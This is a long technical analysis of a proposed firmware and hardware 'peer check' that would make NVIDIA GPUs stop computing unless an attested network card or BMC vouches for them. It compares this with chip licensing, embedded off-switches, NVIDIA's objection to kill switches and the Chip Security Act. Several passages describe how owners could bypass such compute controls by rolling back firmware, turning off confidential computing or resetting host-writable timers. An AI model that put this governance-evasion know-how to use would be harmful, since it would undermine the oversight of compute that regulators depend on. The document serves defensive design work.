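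A shared key is the least suitable choice for a retrofit. Someone would have to install the key in both parts after the owner already had them, and anyone who extracted it could imitate the peer in software. NVIDIA also does not list shared-key support for its network cards.

The GPU also needs a rule for how closely the peer's measurements must match. The strictest of Intel's five examples requires every measurement to match its reference value, so even a changed setting causes a failure. The loosest requires only a certificate from an accepted root and allows any firmware. A sensible rule for a peer check would require the firmware and security settings to match but let ordinary settings vary, so that an operator could change the speed of a network port without idling a GPU.

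The approved hashes could come from NVIDIA's reference files. According to the *ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes*, these files have been available from NVIDIA's online service since firmware version 40.48.1000, and NVIDIA plans to stop bundling them with the firmware. The driver could deliver the hashes to the GPU as a signed list.

The owner might deliver an old list that still approves flawed firmware. To prevent this, each new release of the FSP's firmware could set the oldest list version it accepts. The GPU would then need no extra protected storage, though an old list would keep working until the next GPU update.

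Security version numbers would reduce the upkeep. Instead of looking up a hash, the GPU could accept any firmware with the maker's signature and a security version of, say, 12 or higher. Routine releases would then pass without a new list. The maker would have to include the monitoring function in every release from security version 12 onwards, and the peer would have to report its security version, which ConnectX-9 does but older cards may not.

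### The check at start-up

The natural place for the check is just before the FSP starts the small loader that brings up the GSP. The sequence would be:

1. The driver asks the FSP to start the loader, as it does now.
2. The FSP holds the loader back and prepares SPDM requests for the network card, including a fresh nonce.
3. The driver carries the requests to the card and brings back its certificates and signed measurements.
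4. The FSP checks the certificate chain against its trust anchor, the signature against the nonce, and the firmware against the approved list.
5. If everything passes, the FSP starts the loader, and the GPU finishes starting.

By the time the driver loads, the host's operating system is running, and the network card and BMC normally are too. A check at that point would therefore not leave the GPU and the other part waiting for each other.

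If the driver carries messages between the GPU and the card, the two need no new wiring or direct management link. The owner could block the messages but could not forge an answer, as with a request that passes through the BMC.

NVIDIA's GPUs and network cards already have compatible cryptography. NVIDIA (2025) lists the P-384 elliptic curve and the SHA-384 hash function for its network cards, and NVIDIA's driver selects the same pair for the GPU's signatures. The driver also uses libspdm, which includes code for both requesters and responders, so NVIDIA would not have to implement the protocol from scratch.

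However, the processor that signs for the GPU may not be the FSP. If the FSP could not run the SPDM code, the loader on the GSP might run it instead. In confidential computing mode, the GSP already answers SPDM requests before its main firmware starts. But the loader comes with the driver, so an owner could supply an older NVIDIA-signed loader that lacked the check. The FSP would therefore still need new firmware, at least to reject old loaders.

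### Permission that expires

After start-up, the GSP would take over. Each valid answer from the peer could let the GPU run for 15 minutes, with a new request every five minutes. That would allow about three attempts to get an answer before the GPU had to stop. If the owner removed the peer card, the GPU would run for at most 15 more minutes. Restarting it would not add another 15 minutes, because the FSP would first require a new answer.

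The load on the card would be small. Even if each answer took a full second, one GPU would occupy the card's security controller for 1/300 of the time, or about 0.3%. Eight GPUs sharing a card would occupy it for about 2.7%.

The GPU would also need a timer that the owner cannot alter. Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles for firmware that requires long-term licences. A 15-minute permission can rely on a simpler timer, because the permission ends whenever the GPU loses power and the timer doesn't have to keep counting while the power is off. If the GPU counted cycles, slowing its clock would make the permission last longer but wouldn't allow any more computation.

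NVIDIA's network cards do not list support for the key exchange that a session requires, so the GPU would renew its permission to run by requesting signed measurements from the card again. With a BMC that supports mutual authentication, the GPU could open a session and rely on heartbeats between full checks. NVIDIA's driver declares support for replacing keys during a session, which would suit training runs that last for weeks. But a comment in the driver's code mentions a setting that can override the heartbeat period, and the owner must not be able to control that setting if the GPU relies on a peer check.

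Stopping the GPU's work may be harder than detecting that the peer is gone. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver, while CUDA programs can also send work through SEC2 and the copy engines. The GSP may therefore be able to refuse resources to a new program but not stop one already running. Resetting the GPU would stop everything, but any unsaved work would be lost.

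Slowing the GPU before stopping it would be less disruptive than stopping it immediately. GPUs already lower their clock speeds to stay within power and temperature limits, so NVIDIA might be able to reuse that mechanism. In most large training runs, the GPUs must repeatedly wait for the slowest one, so a single slow GPU would slow the whole run, alerting the operator while leaving time to save the work. Large developers are used to interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days.

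### Who signs the update

NVIDIA would have to sign the GPU firmware that contains the peer check, because the FSP will not run code that NVIDIA has not signed. Petrie and Aarne point out that an outside group could build a monitor without the GPU maker's help, since other companies make some of the components around an accelerator. The peer check would still need NVIDIA's help because it changes the GPU's own firmware. The peer's maker would sign the peer's firmware, and a regulator could sign the list of approved versions.

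Petrie and Aarne propose that no single party should control such updates. The device would hash the update, count the valid signatures from different authorised parties, and install the update only if at least *k* of the *n* parties had signed. For example, a code change might need four signatures out of five, while a change to a setting within an agreed range might need three.

A retrofit could apply this scheme to the list of approved peers, but probably not to the firmware. The GPU's unchangeable start-up code would still accept any sufficiently recent firmware with NVIDIA's signature, including a later release without the peer check. NVIDIA could split control of its signing key among several organisations, but the GPU could not verify that it had done so. Having to trust NVIDIA may be acceptable within one country, where a regulator can give the company orders, but it would be a serious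 weakness in a treaty between rival states.

### Getting it onto GPUs already in use

NVIDIA already has a way to distribute the update. In *Version 25.12.2*, the release notes for its DGX H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA tells operators to download the firmware from its support portal. One archive covers the whole server, with a separate package for the GPU tray. Updating the CPU tray alone from version 25.10.1 takes about 85 minutes.

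NVIDIA also releases matching driver and firmware versions for different parts. For the DGX GB200, it lists the GPU driver, ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 versions that it tested together, along with a signed bundle of firmware for the GPUs and their external root of trust. It could release a peer check, the matching network-card firmware and the list of approved hashes in the same way.

But operators choose whether to install these releases, so Petrie and Aarne say that voluntary updates are not enough to enforce a new rule. They suggest that accelerators should need a periodic licence that states the oldest firmware version allowed. A three-month licence would let an owner delay an update by at most three months.

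This could keep a peer check up to date, but it could not get the first version installed. GPUs now in service do not need a licence to run, so the pressure to install that version has to come from outside the chip.

NVIDIA could apply some of that pressure through its software. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver, so NVIDIA could include the renewal code in every new driver and offer new features only in those drivers. Owners could stay on an old driver, but they would gradually lose bug fixes and support for new software.

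A government could go further and make it illegal to operate the GPUs without the update. It could check compliance remotely on GPUs that support attestation, because the signed report identifies the individual GPU and its firmware. A regulator with a register of GPUs could request a report from each one and investigate any that did not return one. Remote checks would work on Hopper and probably Blackwell, but not on the older A100.

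These methods work best against an owner who wants to appear compliant. Petrie and Aarne call such an owner a covert adversary and expect AI companies under domestic regulation to behave this way, since a whistleblower or an inspection could expose them. A state that openly rejected the rule would not install the update, and nothing in its existing GPUs would force it to.

### Blocking the way back

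A report that a GPU has the update proves little if the owner can reinstall the old firmware the next day. Rollback protection would prevent that, so the report would stay valid for longer.

NVIDIA already documents a limit of this kind for Hopper. The *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which covers supported firmware for NVIDIA's confidential computing modes, says that customers who use Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier, because NVIDIA does not support the downgrade. The December 2025 release for DGX H100 and H200 contains GPU tray package 1.8.1, which appears to follow the same numbering and so would be past this limit.

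"Not supported" could mean several things. The GPU itself may reject the older firmware, perhaps because the update changed a fuse. NVIDIA's installer may block it, in which case an owner might write it directly to the flash memory. Or the older version may install normally, and NVIDIA may decline to help if something goes wrong. A peer check would be hard to remove only if the GPU itself rejects the older firmware.

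The limit would also have to cover the firmware that comes with the driver. Suppose NVIDIA puts the start-up check in the FSP's firmware and the renewal code in the GSP's. An owner could keep the new FSP firmware but install last year's driver, which includes signed GSP firmware without the renewal code. The GPU would check its peer once and then run without renewals. To prevent this, the FSP would have to enforce a minimum version for everything it starts, and the loader would have to do the same for the GSP's main firmware. It is unclear whether they do so now.

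Blocking old versions has a drawback, because new firmware sometimes fails. In its compatibility matrix, NVIDIA warns that Hopper firmware 1.6.0 can make a GPU disappear from the PCIe bus during start-up in one of the protected modes, and recommends 1.7.0 for that mode. If a release with the peer check had a similar fault, owners would want to go back to an older version.

Intel describes a compromise in which the device raises its minimum firmware version only after the new firmware has passed a self-test. A GPU with a peer check could raise its minimum after its first successful exchange with the peer. But an owner could then avoid the increase by never completing an exchange, so the new firmware should refuse ordinary work until it has raised the minimum.

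Rollback protection matters less for the peer, because the GPU can reject old firmware by its hash. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* say that returning to a version before 40.45.1020 is not supported, but again do not say whether or how the card prevents it.

### With confidential computing turned off

The most important unknown is whether the GPU could still enforce the peer check outside confidential computing mode. Most of the GPU's existing barriers depend on that mode, and an owner that runs its own models can turn it off.

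New firmware could force confidential computing to stay on, but this might defeat the purpose of the monitor. Petrie and Aarne note that, when they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing stopped third-party devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. A monitor in a replacement network card would therefore lose one of its best sources of information. It could still read traffic between servers, unless the owner's software encrypted it.

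Putting the check in the FSP avoids this conflict. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP starts the GSP during normal start-up, so it could require proof from the peer in either mode. To get around the check, the owner would have to run the GPU without the GSP's main firmware. Some earlier generations allowed this, because NVIDIA's driver could manage the GPU from the host processor. If Hopper allows it, the FSP would have to block that too.

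The harder problem is protecting the check after start-up. Gu and colleagues say that with confidential computing off, a server's administrator can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. If the timer for the 15-minute permission were in one of those registers, the owner could keep resetting it. About 80% of the researchers' reads in that mode returned error codes, which could mean either that the GPU still protects some registers or that there were no registers at those addresses. The peer check needs at least a timer and a stop control that the host cannot change.

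Researchers with a spare H100 could settle some of this without NVIDIA's help. They could install GPU package 1.8.1, try to return to 1.7.1 by writing the flash memory directly, and repeat the test with confidential computing on and off. They could also give the updated GPU an old driver and see whether the FSP accepts the driver's loader. If the GPU accepted the old firmware or the old loader, a peer check would need stronger rollback protection than Hopper now has. NVIDIA would still have to say whether the FSP has enough memory for the SPDM code, and whether the GSP can stop a running job in a way the host cannot reverse.

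## The case that a peer check needs new silicon

If tests showed that an updated H100 still accepts last year's firmware, or that the host can change all of the GPU's timers and stop controls, more firmware would not solve the problem. Even if the tests found neither flaw, the peer check would last only as long as NVIDIA kept signing releases that contain it. A rule that binds the GPU's owner, and perhaps its maker too, must be built into parts of the chip that neither can rewrite later.

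Firmware may be unable to supply six things: boot code that enforces the peer check, a trust anchor in fuses, storage that nobody can reset, trustworthy time, a way for the GPU itself to contact the peer, and a hardware gate on the compute engines. Some of these need a new chip, but others need at most a change to the circuit board.

### What an open root of trust contains

NVIDIA does not publish the design of its security processors, so the best public comparison is Caliptra, an open root of trust that chip makers can build into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specifies version 2.1, including the boot code and fuses, for use in data-centre CPUs, GPUs and DPUs. The design should take up less than one square millimetre of a large chip. In *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) announced this version for Microsoft as a complete security subsystem, whereas version 1.0 covered identity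 and measurement.

In its fuller configuration, Caliptra starts a chip as follows:

1. Unchangeable boot code signals that it is ready for firmware.
2. The BMC, or a similar part, sends Caliptra's firmware over I3C in blocks of 256 bytes.
3. The boot code checks the firmware's signatures, measures it and starts it.
4. The BMC sends a signed list of the chip's other firmware.
5. Caliptra checks each further piece of firmware against the list before allowing it to run.

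A GPU built this way could not start without a BMC or a substitute. This falls short of a peer check because Caliptra checks the firmware and not its sender, as NVIDIA's FSP does when the driver sends firmware. An owner could replace the BMC with a cheap controller that sent the same signed files.

CHIPS Alliance designed Caliptra to let a chip prove its own state to others, so it suits the peer better than the GPU. It even helps with devices that update their firmware without restarting and then keep reporting the old version. Caliptra keeps a running hash of such updates:

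new value = H(old value ‖ measurement of the new firmware)

Suppose one BMC chip moves from version A to B to C without a restart, while another goes straight from A to C. Both now run C, but their running hashes differ. A GPU that received the update log could recompute the hash and reject the first chip if version B was flawed.

To make a GPU check its peer, a chip maker would have to add code that requests the peer's attestation, a trust anchor for verifying it, and an action for the GPU to take if the check fails.

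### Boot code and fuses

Boot code in read-only memory never changes, so a check there would survive every update. Caliptra's boot code verifies firmware in 12 steps, none of which involves another device. The steps include comparing the signing keys with hashes stored in fuses, rejecting revoked keys and refusing old versions.

Permanent code also can't be patched, so if a GPU's boot code had contained the SPDM flaw that Cremers and colleagues found, the flaw would have stayed in that GPU permanently. It would be safer to leave the SPDM exchange in firmware and have the boot code require a second signature on that firmware, from someone other than the maker.

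Caliptra firmware already carries two signatures, one from the chip's maker and one from its owner. If the fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, the boot code accepts only firmware also signed with that key. A regulator's key could replace the owner's, and NVIDIA could then no longer remove the peer check on its own. This would matter most in a treaty between rival states.

The chip maker would have to block one way of bypassing the second signature. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* describes an optional ownership-transfer feature that can let a new owner's key take precedence over the one in the fuses.

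The GPU also needs a trust anchor for the peer. Its fuses need only hold a 384-bit hash of the peer's certificate, which the GPU can use to check a certificate supplied by the host. Caliptra's fuse map, which CHIPS Alliance has marked as due for an update, has hashes for firmware-signing keys but none for other devices' keys. One field in the map has 416 unused bits, enough for a peer's hash, but chip makers don't have to build physical fuses for them.

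A single hash could cover several peer makers if it were the hash of a list of their keys. Caliptra does this for the chip maker's own keys, with up to four elliptic-curve keys on the list and a fuse to revoke each one.

Storing a peer's trust anchor in the spare fuses of existing GPUs would give limited protection. The boot code in those GPUs isn't written to use the fuses this way, so reading them would be left to the firmware, and a later release could ignore them. The fused anchor would give much more protection if it came with new boot code that used it.

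### Storage and time

The GPU must store some information while it is switched off, such as which peer it accepts and the oldest approved list it may use. Fuses would stop an owner from restoring old records, but they run out. Caliptra's rollback counters support at least 64 steps. Sixty-four steps would last 16 years if the GPU used one each quarter, but only 16 hours if it used one for every 15-minute permission to work. Frequent records would need rewritable memory that is protected against restoring old contents, perhaps in a secure chip on the GPU's circuit board.

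Caliptra also has a fuse that permanently turns off rollback protection, for servers in which another chip provides that protection. Some chips may allow this fuse to be blown after they leave the factory. CHIPS Alliance requires authorisation for such changes but lets the chip maker decide how the authorisation works. In a GPU with a peer check, an owner who could blow this fuse could load old firmware from then on, so the maker should leave the fuse out.

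Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a requirement because some rules depend on dates. For example, a GPU needs to know the date to enforce a three-month licence or reject an expired certificate. Caliptra largely avoids the need to check dates because its long-term identity certificate is valid until the end of 9999. Its watchdog timers detect code that has stopped responding, but do not provide the date.

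A clock that keeps running without power needs a battery, which means changing the circuit board. Alternatively, the GPU could send a nonce to an outside server and receive a signed time in return. The owner could delay the reply but could not reuse an old one, and the GPU could reject any reply that took longer than a minute. The GPU would depend on reaching the server, but this method needs no new hardware, so the need to know the time is a poor reason to wait for a new chip.

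### A way to contact the peer

In the firmware design, NVIDIA's driver carries the messages between the GPU and the network card. An owner who controls the driver can block these messages but can't forge an answer. A separate path would mainly let the GPU check its peer before the driver loads and keep checking if the driver crashed.

Data Object Exchange, PCIe's usual mailbox for SPDM, would not provide that path. The host always starts the exchange by writing a message and setting a "go" bit, then waits for the device to signal that its answer is ready.

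I3C is more promising because a device on the bus can send an interrupt to the controller over the same wires. Caliptra's control unit, a small processor that runs the chip maker's own management code, can already use these interrupts to return data to a BMC during start-up. A GPU with an I3C link to the BMC might therefore need only new firmware at both ends, but a direct link to a network card could require new wiring on the circuit board.

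Existing software for these chips is also written for requests that come from outside the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra SPDM VDM Commands* describes how a BMC uses SPDM messages to carry management commands to the chip. OpenPRoT's SPDM library, which began as a copy of Caliptra's, so far contains only the responder's half of the protocol, without encrypted sessions.

### A gate on the compute engines

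A hardware gate would hold the compute engines in reset, or cut off their clock signal, until a protected processor set a bit that the host could not write. This gate is the part that firmware is least able to replace, because when confidential computing is off, the host may be able to overwrite a stop command.

When Caliptra approves a piece of firmware, it sets a "GO" bit that controls a physical wire, and a chip maker can design a processor that will not run until the wire is on. In a GPU, a similar wire could lead to the compute engines. CHIPS Alliance leaves everything beyond Caliptra's own boundary to the chip maker, so the maker would have to design that connection and build it into the die.

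The gate also has to close if the peer disappears. When Caliptra replaces the control unit's firmware, it clears the GO bit, and the hardware signals the processor to finish its current work. The hardware resets the processor after the processor acknowledges the signal. A GPU could use the same sequence to let a training run save its work, but the sequence would need a deadline, because the owner's software could otherwise withhold the acknowledgement indefinitely.

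Debugging functions could also let an attacker bypass the gate. Caliptra erases its secrets before it unlocks its debug port, and a GPU should close the gate at the same moment. A single gate also gives an attacker just one place to tamper with physically, which is one reason some researchers would instead spread thousands of small locks across the chip.

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that CUDA programs can run only after attestation succeeds. This gate appears to be the READY setting, which an owner can avoid by turning confidential computing off.

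### PCIe encryption and TDISP

Two newer PCIe features could supply other parts of a peer check. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts bus traffic and detects changes to it. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine use a device directly once the device has locked its settings.

Nertney and Mandakolathur list both features for Blackwell, if the host processor, firmware and driver also support them. Any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU must be able to pass encrypted traffic. Hopper GPUs use a slower method, in which the processor and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory.

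The two features work together:

1. Trusted software on the host opens an SPDM session with the device and checks its identity and firmware.
2. It sends the device keys for encrypting PCIe traffic.
3. It tells the device to lock its settings, then reads a report of them.
4. If the report is acceptable, it starts the device, which can now exchange data with the virtual machine's protected memory.

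The device gives the virtual machine evidence to prove itself, and *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) defines a standard format for that evidence. For a peer check, the GPU would have to refuse step 4 until a BMC or network card had also proved itself. A GPU maker could add this rule without changing the protocol's messages, since CHIPS Alliance leaves the code that carries out these commands to the chip maker. But step 4 controls only access to a protected virtual machine. An owner could ignore TDISP and run the GPU in its ordinary mode, so the rule would still need the compute gate.

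IDE could make a network card harder to replace after the check. If the GPU and an approved card encrypted their traffic with keys that only they held, a substitute card could not read it or send anything the GPU would accept. The GPU and the card would both need to support IDE, and the GPU would have to help choose the keys instead of taking them from the host. Even then, removing the card would not stop a model that fits in one server from running.

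According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode let the BMC read only basic health data. A BMC that monitored how its owner used the GPUs would need some of the access that this mode removes.

### Which changes need a new chip

The table assumes that the firmware already performs the rest of the peer check.

| Function | Closest known hardware | Smallest likely change |
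|---|---|---|
| Rule in boot code | Caliptra's second signature on firmware | New boot code, and so a revised chip |
| Peer trust anchor in fuses | Caliptra's fused hashes of firmware keys | Spare fuses, plus new boot code to read them |
| Storage nobody can reset | Caliptra's fuse counters | Spare fuses for rare changes; circuit board for frequent ones |
| Trustworthy time | Caliptra's watchdog timers, which do not tell the date | Firmware, with signed time from outside; circuit board for a clock with a battery |
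| Way to contact the peer | I3C interrupts | Firmware for a BMC; perhaps circuit board for a network card |
| Gate on the compute engines | Caliptra's GO wires | New circuits on the die |

The boot code, the fused anchor and the gate are the real reasons a peer check would need new silicon. The first two might fit into a minor revision of a chip, but the gate affects the part that does the arithmetic, where a mistake would have the worst consequences.

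### From 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long it would take for accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware to displace the rest:

| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Add the change to all leading accelerator designs | 1 to 4 years |
| Wait until older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI development | 2.7 to 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 to 7.9 years |

If the chip maker began serious work this month, the process would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. By then, most of this decade's new data centres would already be running.

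The first range is a rough guess. NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules, and Petrie and Aarne mention only that, according to some sources, major architectural changes take three years. Their estimate is also for a complete guarantee processor. New boot code and a few hundred fuses might take less time if the maker could fit them into a chip it was already designing.

The second range comes from an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI of NVIDIA's installed computing power. Petrie and Aarne assume this total keeps growing quickly, so new chips soon outnumber old ones. They note that slower growth would lengthen the wait, and they doubt the trend can continue past 2030, when AI might need a significant share of the world's electricity.

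A simple calculation shows how much growth matters. Suppose every chip sold after a certain date has the new hardware, nobody retires an old chip, and total computing power doubles every D years. After t years, the old chips' share is

share = 2^(−t/D)

The share falls to 10% after about 3.3 doublings of computing power. That takes 2.5 years if computing power doubles every 9 months, 3.3 years if it doubles every 12 months, and 5 years if it doubles every 18 months. Petrie and Aarne's range of 2.7 to 3.9 years would match doubling times of about 10 to 14 months, if 10% is a fair threshold for "no longer useful".

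Their turnover figures date from before April 2025. NVIDIA's later documents suggest that GPU generations overlap for a long time. Its August 2025 white paper covers both Hopper and Blackwell, and it released new firmware for DGX H100 servers in December 2025, more than three years after announcing the H100. Continued support doesn't show how much frontier training those servers still do. But if makers kept selling old designs after the new hardware arrived, the wait would be longer than calculated.

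Old chips can also be numerous even when they are a small share of the total. In the calculation, they fall to 10% because the total has grown tenfold, and every one of them still works. An owner who wanted to avoid the peer check could buy them second-hand. They might be too slow for the largest training runs, but they would still be useful for smaller ones and for running finished models.

### A partial check in the meantime

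Petrie and Aarne consider firmware and software the fastest routes, although both rely on the limited security of existing devices. A firmware peer check released in mid-2028 would arrive at least two years before new chips could displace the old ones on Petrie and Aarne's schedule. It would also cover Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which can never receive new boot code or a hardware gate.

A partial check may be enough for an AI company that fears exposure, but the argument for new silicon is strong when a state openly rejects the rule.

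Early use would also reveal mistakes while they were still easy to fix. Engineers could learn how often network cards fail the check, how many outages the approved lists cause and whether the SPDM code has more flaws. Petrie and Aarne expect progress on automated checks in software to carry over to dedicated hardware, and the same should be true of the peer check.

People might mistake a partial check for a complete one. If a regulator cut back its inspections because every GPU reported a successful peer check, an owner who found a way around the firmware would be less likely to be caught than before. Chip makers might also use the firmware version as a reason to delay building the hardware version.

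Neither risk justifies leaving existing GPUs without a check for four to eight years. Makers could release the firmware check first and meanwhile start work on the second signature, the fused anchor and the gate. None of these three depends on the details of SPDM, so engineers could begin before settling the whole protocol.

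## The case against making a GPU depend on another part

Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the peer check, as there is no complete design to criticise. But two positions in the wider debate about AI chips count against it. One is that it is acceptable for a chip to refuse to run, as long as it checks a signed licence itself and needs no answer from the parts around it. The other is that chips should have no built-in ability to refuse.

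### A licence that the chip checks itself

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes *offline licensing*, in which an AI chip stops computing once it has used up the allowance in its current licence. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run a 2-gigahertz chip for just under six days.

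The chip would use its licences as follows:

1. At start-up, it searches its own memory for a licence that has the chip's identity number, a valid signature from the regulator, and a higher licence number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

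An owner could store several licences on the chip, so a lost connection would not interrupt work. For chips with no internet connection, the owner could email the regulator a list of their identity numbers and load the licences by hand.

Petrie thought a firmware update could bring licensing to existing chips within a year, with three months for a proof of concept and six for a robust version. The update would rely on some of the same protections as a peer check, including signed firmware and rollback protection. It would also share a weakness, because the regulator's public key would be in firmware that NVIDIA signs, and NVIDIA could replace the key in a later release.

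Step 3 is the hardest to secure because an owner who restored an old copy of the record could use the same licence again. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare fuses, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. With 100 spare fuses and a five-year life, a chip could accept a new licence about every 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could include a nonce in each licence request. It would then need no permanent record, but it could not restart without a reply from the regulator.

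Still, a licence requires much less of the GPU than a peer check does. The GPU needs the regulator's public key and a meter, but not a list of approved network-card firmware, code for opening SPDM connections, or a way to reach another part of the server.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also supports licensing through firmware, and adds a proposal for chips that shut down or limit themselves when moved to an unauthorised place. It presents these measures as a way to supplement export controls by leaving smugglers with fewer working chips, and accepts that they would not provide perfect security.

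### Ten thousand locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the licence check into the chip itself. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*, across the chip. Each block starts with an allowance of zero, generates its own nonce and waits for a licence that matches it. A valid licence raises the allowance, and each operation lowers it. At zero, the block stops doing a small but essential task, such as routing data left or right.

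An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, which would be extremely difficult to do on thousands of chips. The design is mainly meant to defend against a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend. Defending against an openly hostile state is a harder goal.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The regulator's public key is built into the circuit, so neither the owner nor the chip's maker can change it with an update. The design therefore solves the main security problem of the firmware version, but only for future chips.

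The same redundancy also creates more places where a fault can occur. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of a defect, about 1% of chips would contain a defective block. Petrie acknowledges that flaws could stop legitimate work, and expects makers to control these flaws with the methods they already use for other circuits.

Restarts could be a bigger problem. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. But in the main design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and the new nonces make old licences useless. If a storm cut a data centre's power and internet connection together, the chips would stay idle after the power came back until someone delivered new licences. A GPU with a peer check could restart as soon as its network card did.

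Some operators deliberately keep their data centres off the internet. Petrie notes that sending out the roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces each request requires could also raise concerns about leaking data.

### What a network card would add to a licence

A licence controls who may use a chip and for how long, but not what they do with it. A clock cycle counts the same whether the chip is training a new model or answering a customer's question. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or keep a log of computations, but leaves both for future work.

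A network card can record some information that a licence does not provide. The traffic between servers could help show how many of them are working on the same job, unless the owner hides the pattern. A regulator that wants to limit large training runs needs this kind of information, which may not be available from a single GPU.

However, the regulator could get that information without a peer check by requiring a signed report from the network card with every application for a new licence. Petrie already allows applications to include the chip's location and intended use. The regulator's computers would check the card's certificates and firmware hashes against a current list, so the GPU would never have to communicate with the card. If the report was missing or wrong, the regulator would withhold the next licence, and the GPU would stop when the current one ran out.

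This arrangement reacts more slowly. An owner who removed the card a day after receiving a six-day licence could run the GPUs unmonitored for another five days, compared with 15 minutes in the firmware design. That delay may be acceptable for a two-month training run. Licences backed by reports are probably better where owners and regulators are in regular contact. A peer check is more useful if a rule has to take effect within minutes, or if the GPUs must keep working for long periods without contact with a regulator.

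### NVIDIA's objection to kill switches

NVIDIA opposes both kinds of refusal. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post saying that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes the post to David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

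The post's main argument is that attackers could take over any control that can disable a GPU. Its example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The government could use stored copies of the keys to read messages the chip had encrypted, and researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system. A second objection is that owners would not have agreed to the control. The post's analogy for a GPU with a kill switch is a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

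NVIDIA criticises controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". A peer check fits only part of that description, because its rules could be public and it would act inside the server. The owner could decline to install an updated list of approved parts, so nobody could remotely stop a GPU by withdrawing approval from its network card unless the lists had expiry dates. A licence is designed to let the regulator stop a GPU remotely.

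The objection about consent does apply, since a peer check would be pointless if the owner could turn it off. Whether it is acceptable to deny owners that choice is a political question that better engineering would not resolve.

The security argument is partly right. Someone who broke into a server's BMC could block its answers and idle the GPUs, perhaps to demand a ransom. But an attacker who controls the BMC can already switch off the server, and one who controls the network card can already disconnect it from the cluster. The new danger is that the GPUs might stay locked after the operator regained control, if the attacker could install a false list of approved peers and raise the GPU's minimum list version.

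In 2021, NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build than that limit because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

NVIDIA also now requires some customers to accept monitoring. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on November 30 NVIDIA made its free Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether GPUs are where they should be, and already covers more than 100,000 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This is a move towards compulsory monitoring from 2025, when NVIDIA praised monitoring software that customers choose to use,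 but monitoring a GPU is still far from making it refuse to work.

### China's questions about the H20

NVIDIA published its statement in English and Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had summoned NVIDIA executives about a week earlier over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, a Hopper GPU made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any such functions.

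The summons shows that suspicion alone can cause trouble for NVIDIA in a large market, though it is not evidence that the H20 contained a hidden control. A peer check would give foreign buyers something real to object to, particularly if an American company or agency decided which network cards were approved. NVIDIA could publish the check's design, but its firmware is closed, so a foreign government would struggle to confirm that the GPU contained no other controls.

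### What the US Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is the US bill closest to this subject. It aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced AI chips to countries such as China, and its supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report of December 3 that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed to attach the Act and two other export bills to the defence bill. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the package.

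The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, drafted for the House in June does not require a peer check. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must help to verify that nobody has illegally diverted the chip. The options include:

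- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site;
- statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks, in which a chip exchanges messages with a server at a known place;
- any other method that gives the department significant confidence.

A peer check could at most be part of the last option, and it would fit poorly because an approved network card's signature does not show which country the card is in.

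The draft also provides that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A peer check that stopped a GPU would almost certainly be such a mechanism. A similar clause covers GPUs inside the United States, so the Act would not reach most American AI companies' domestic data centres.

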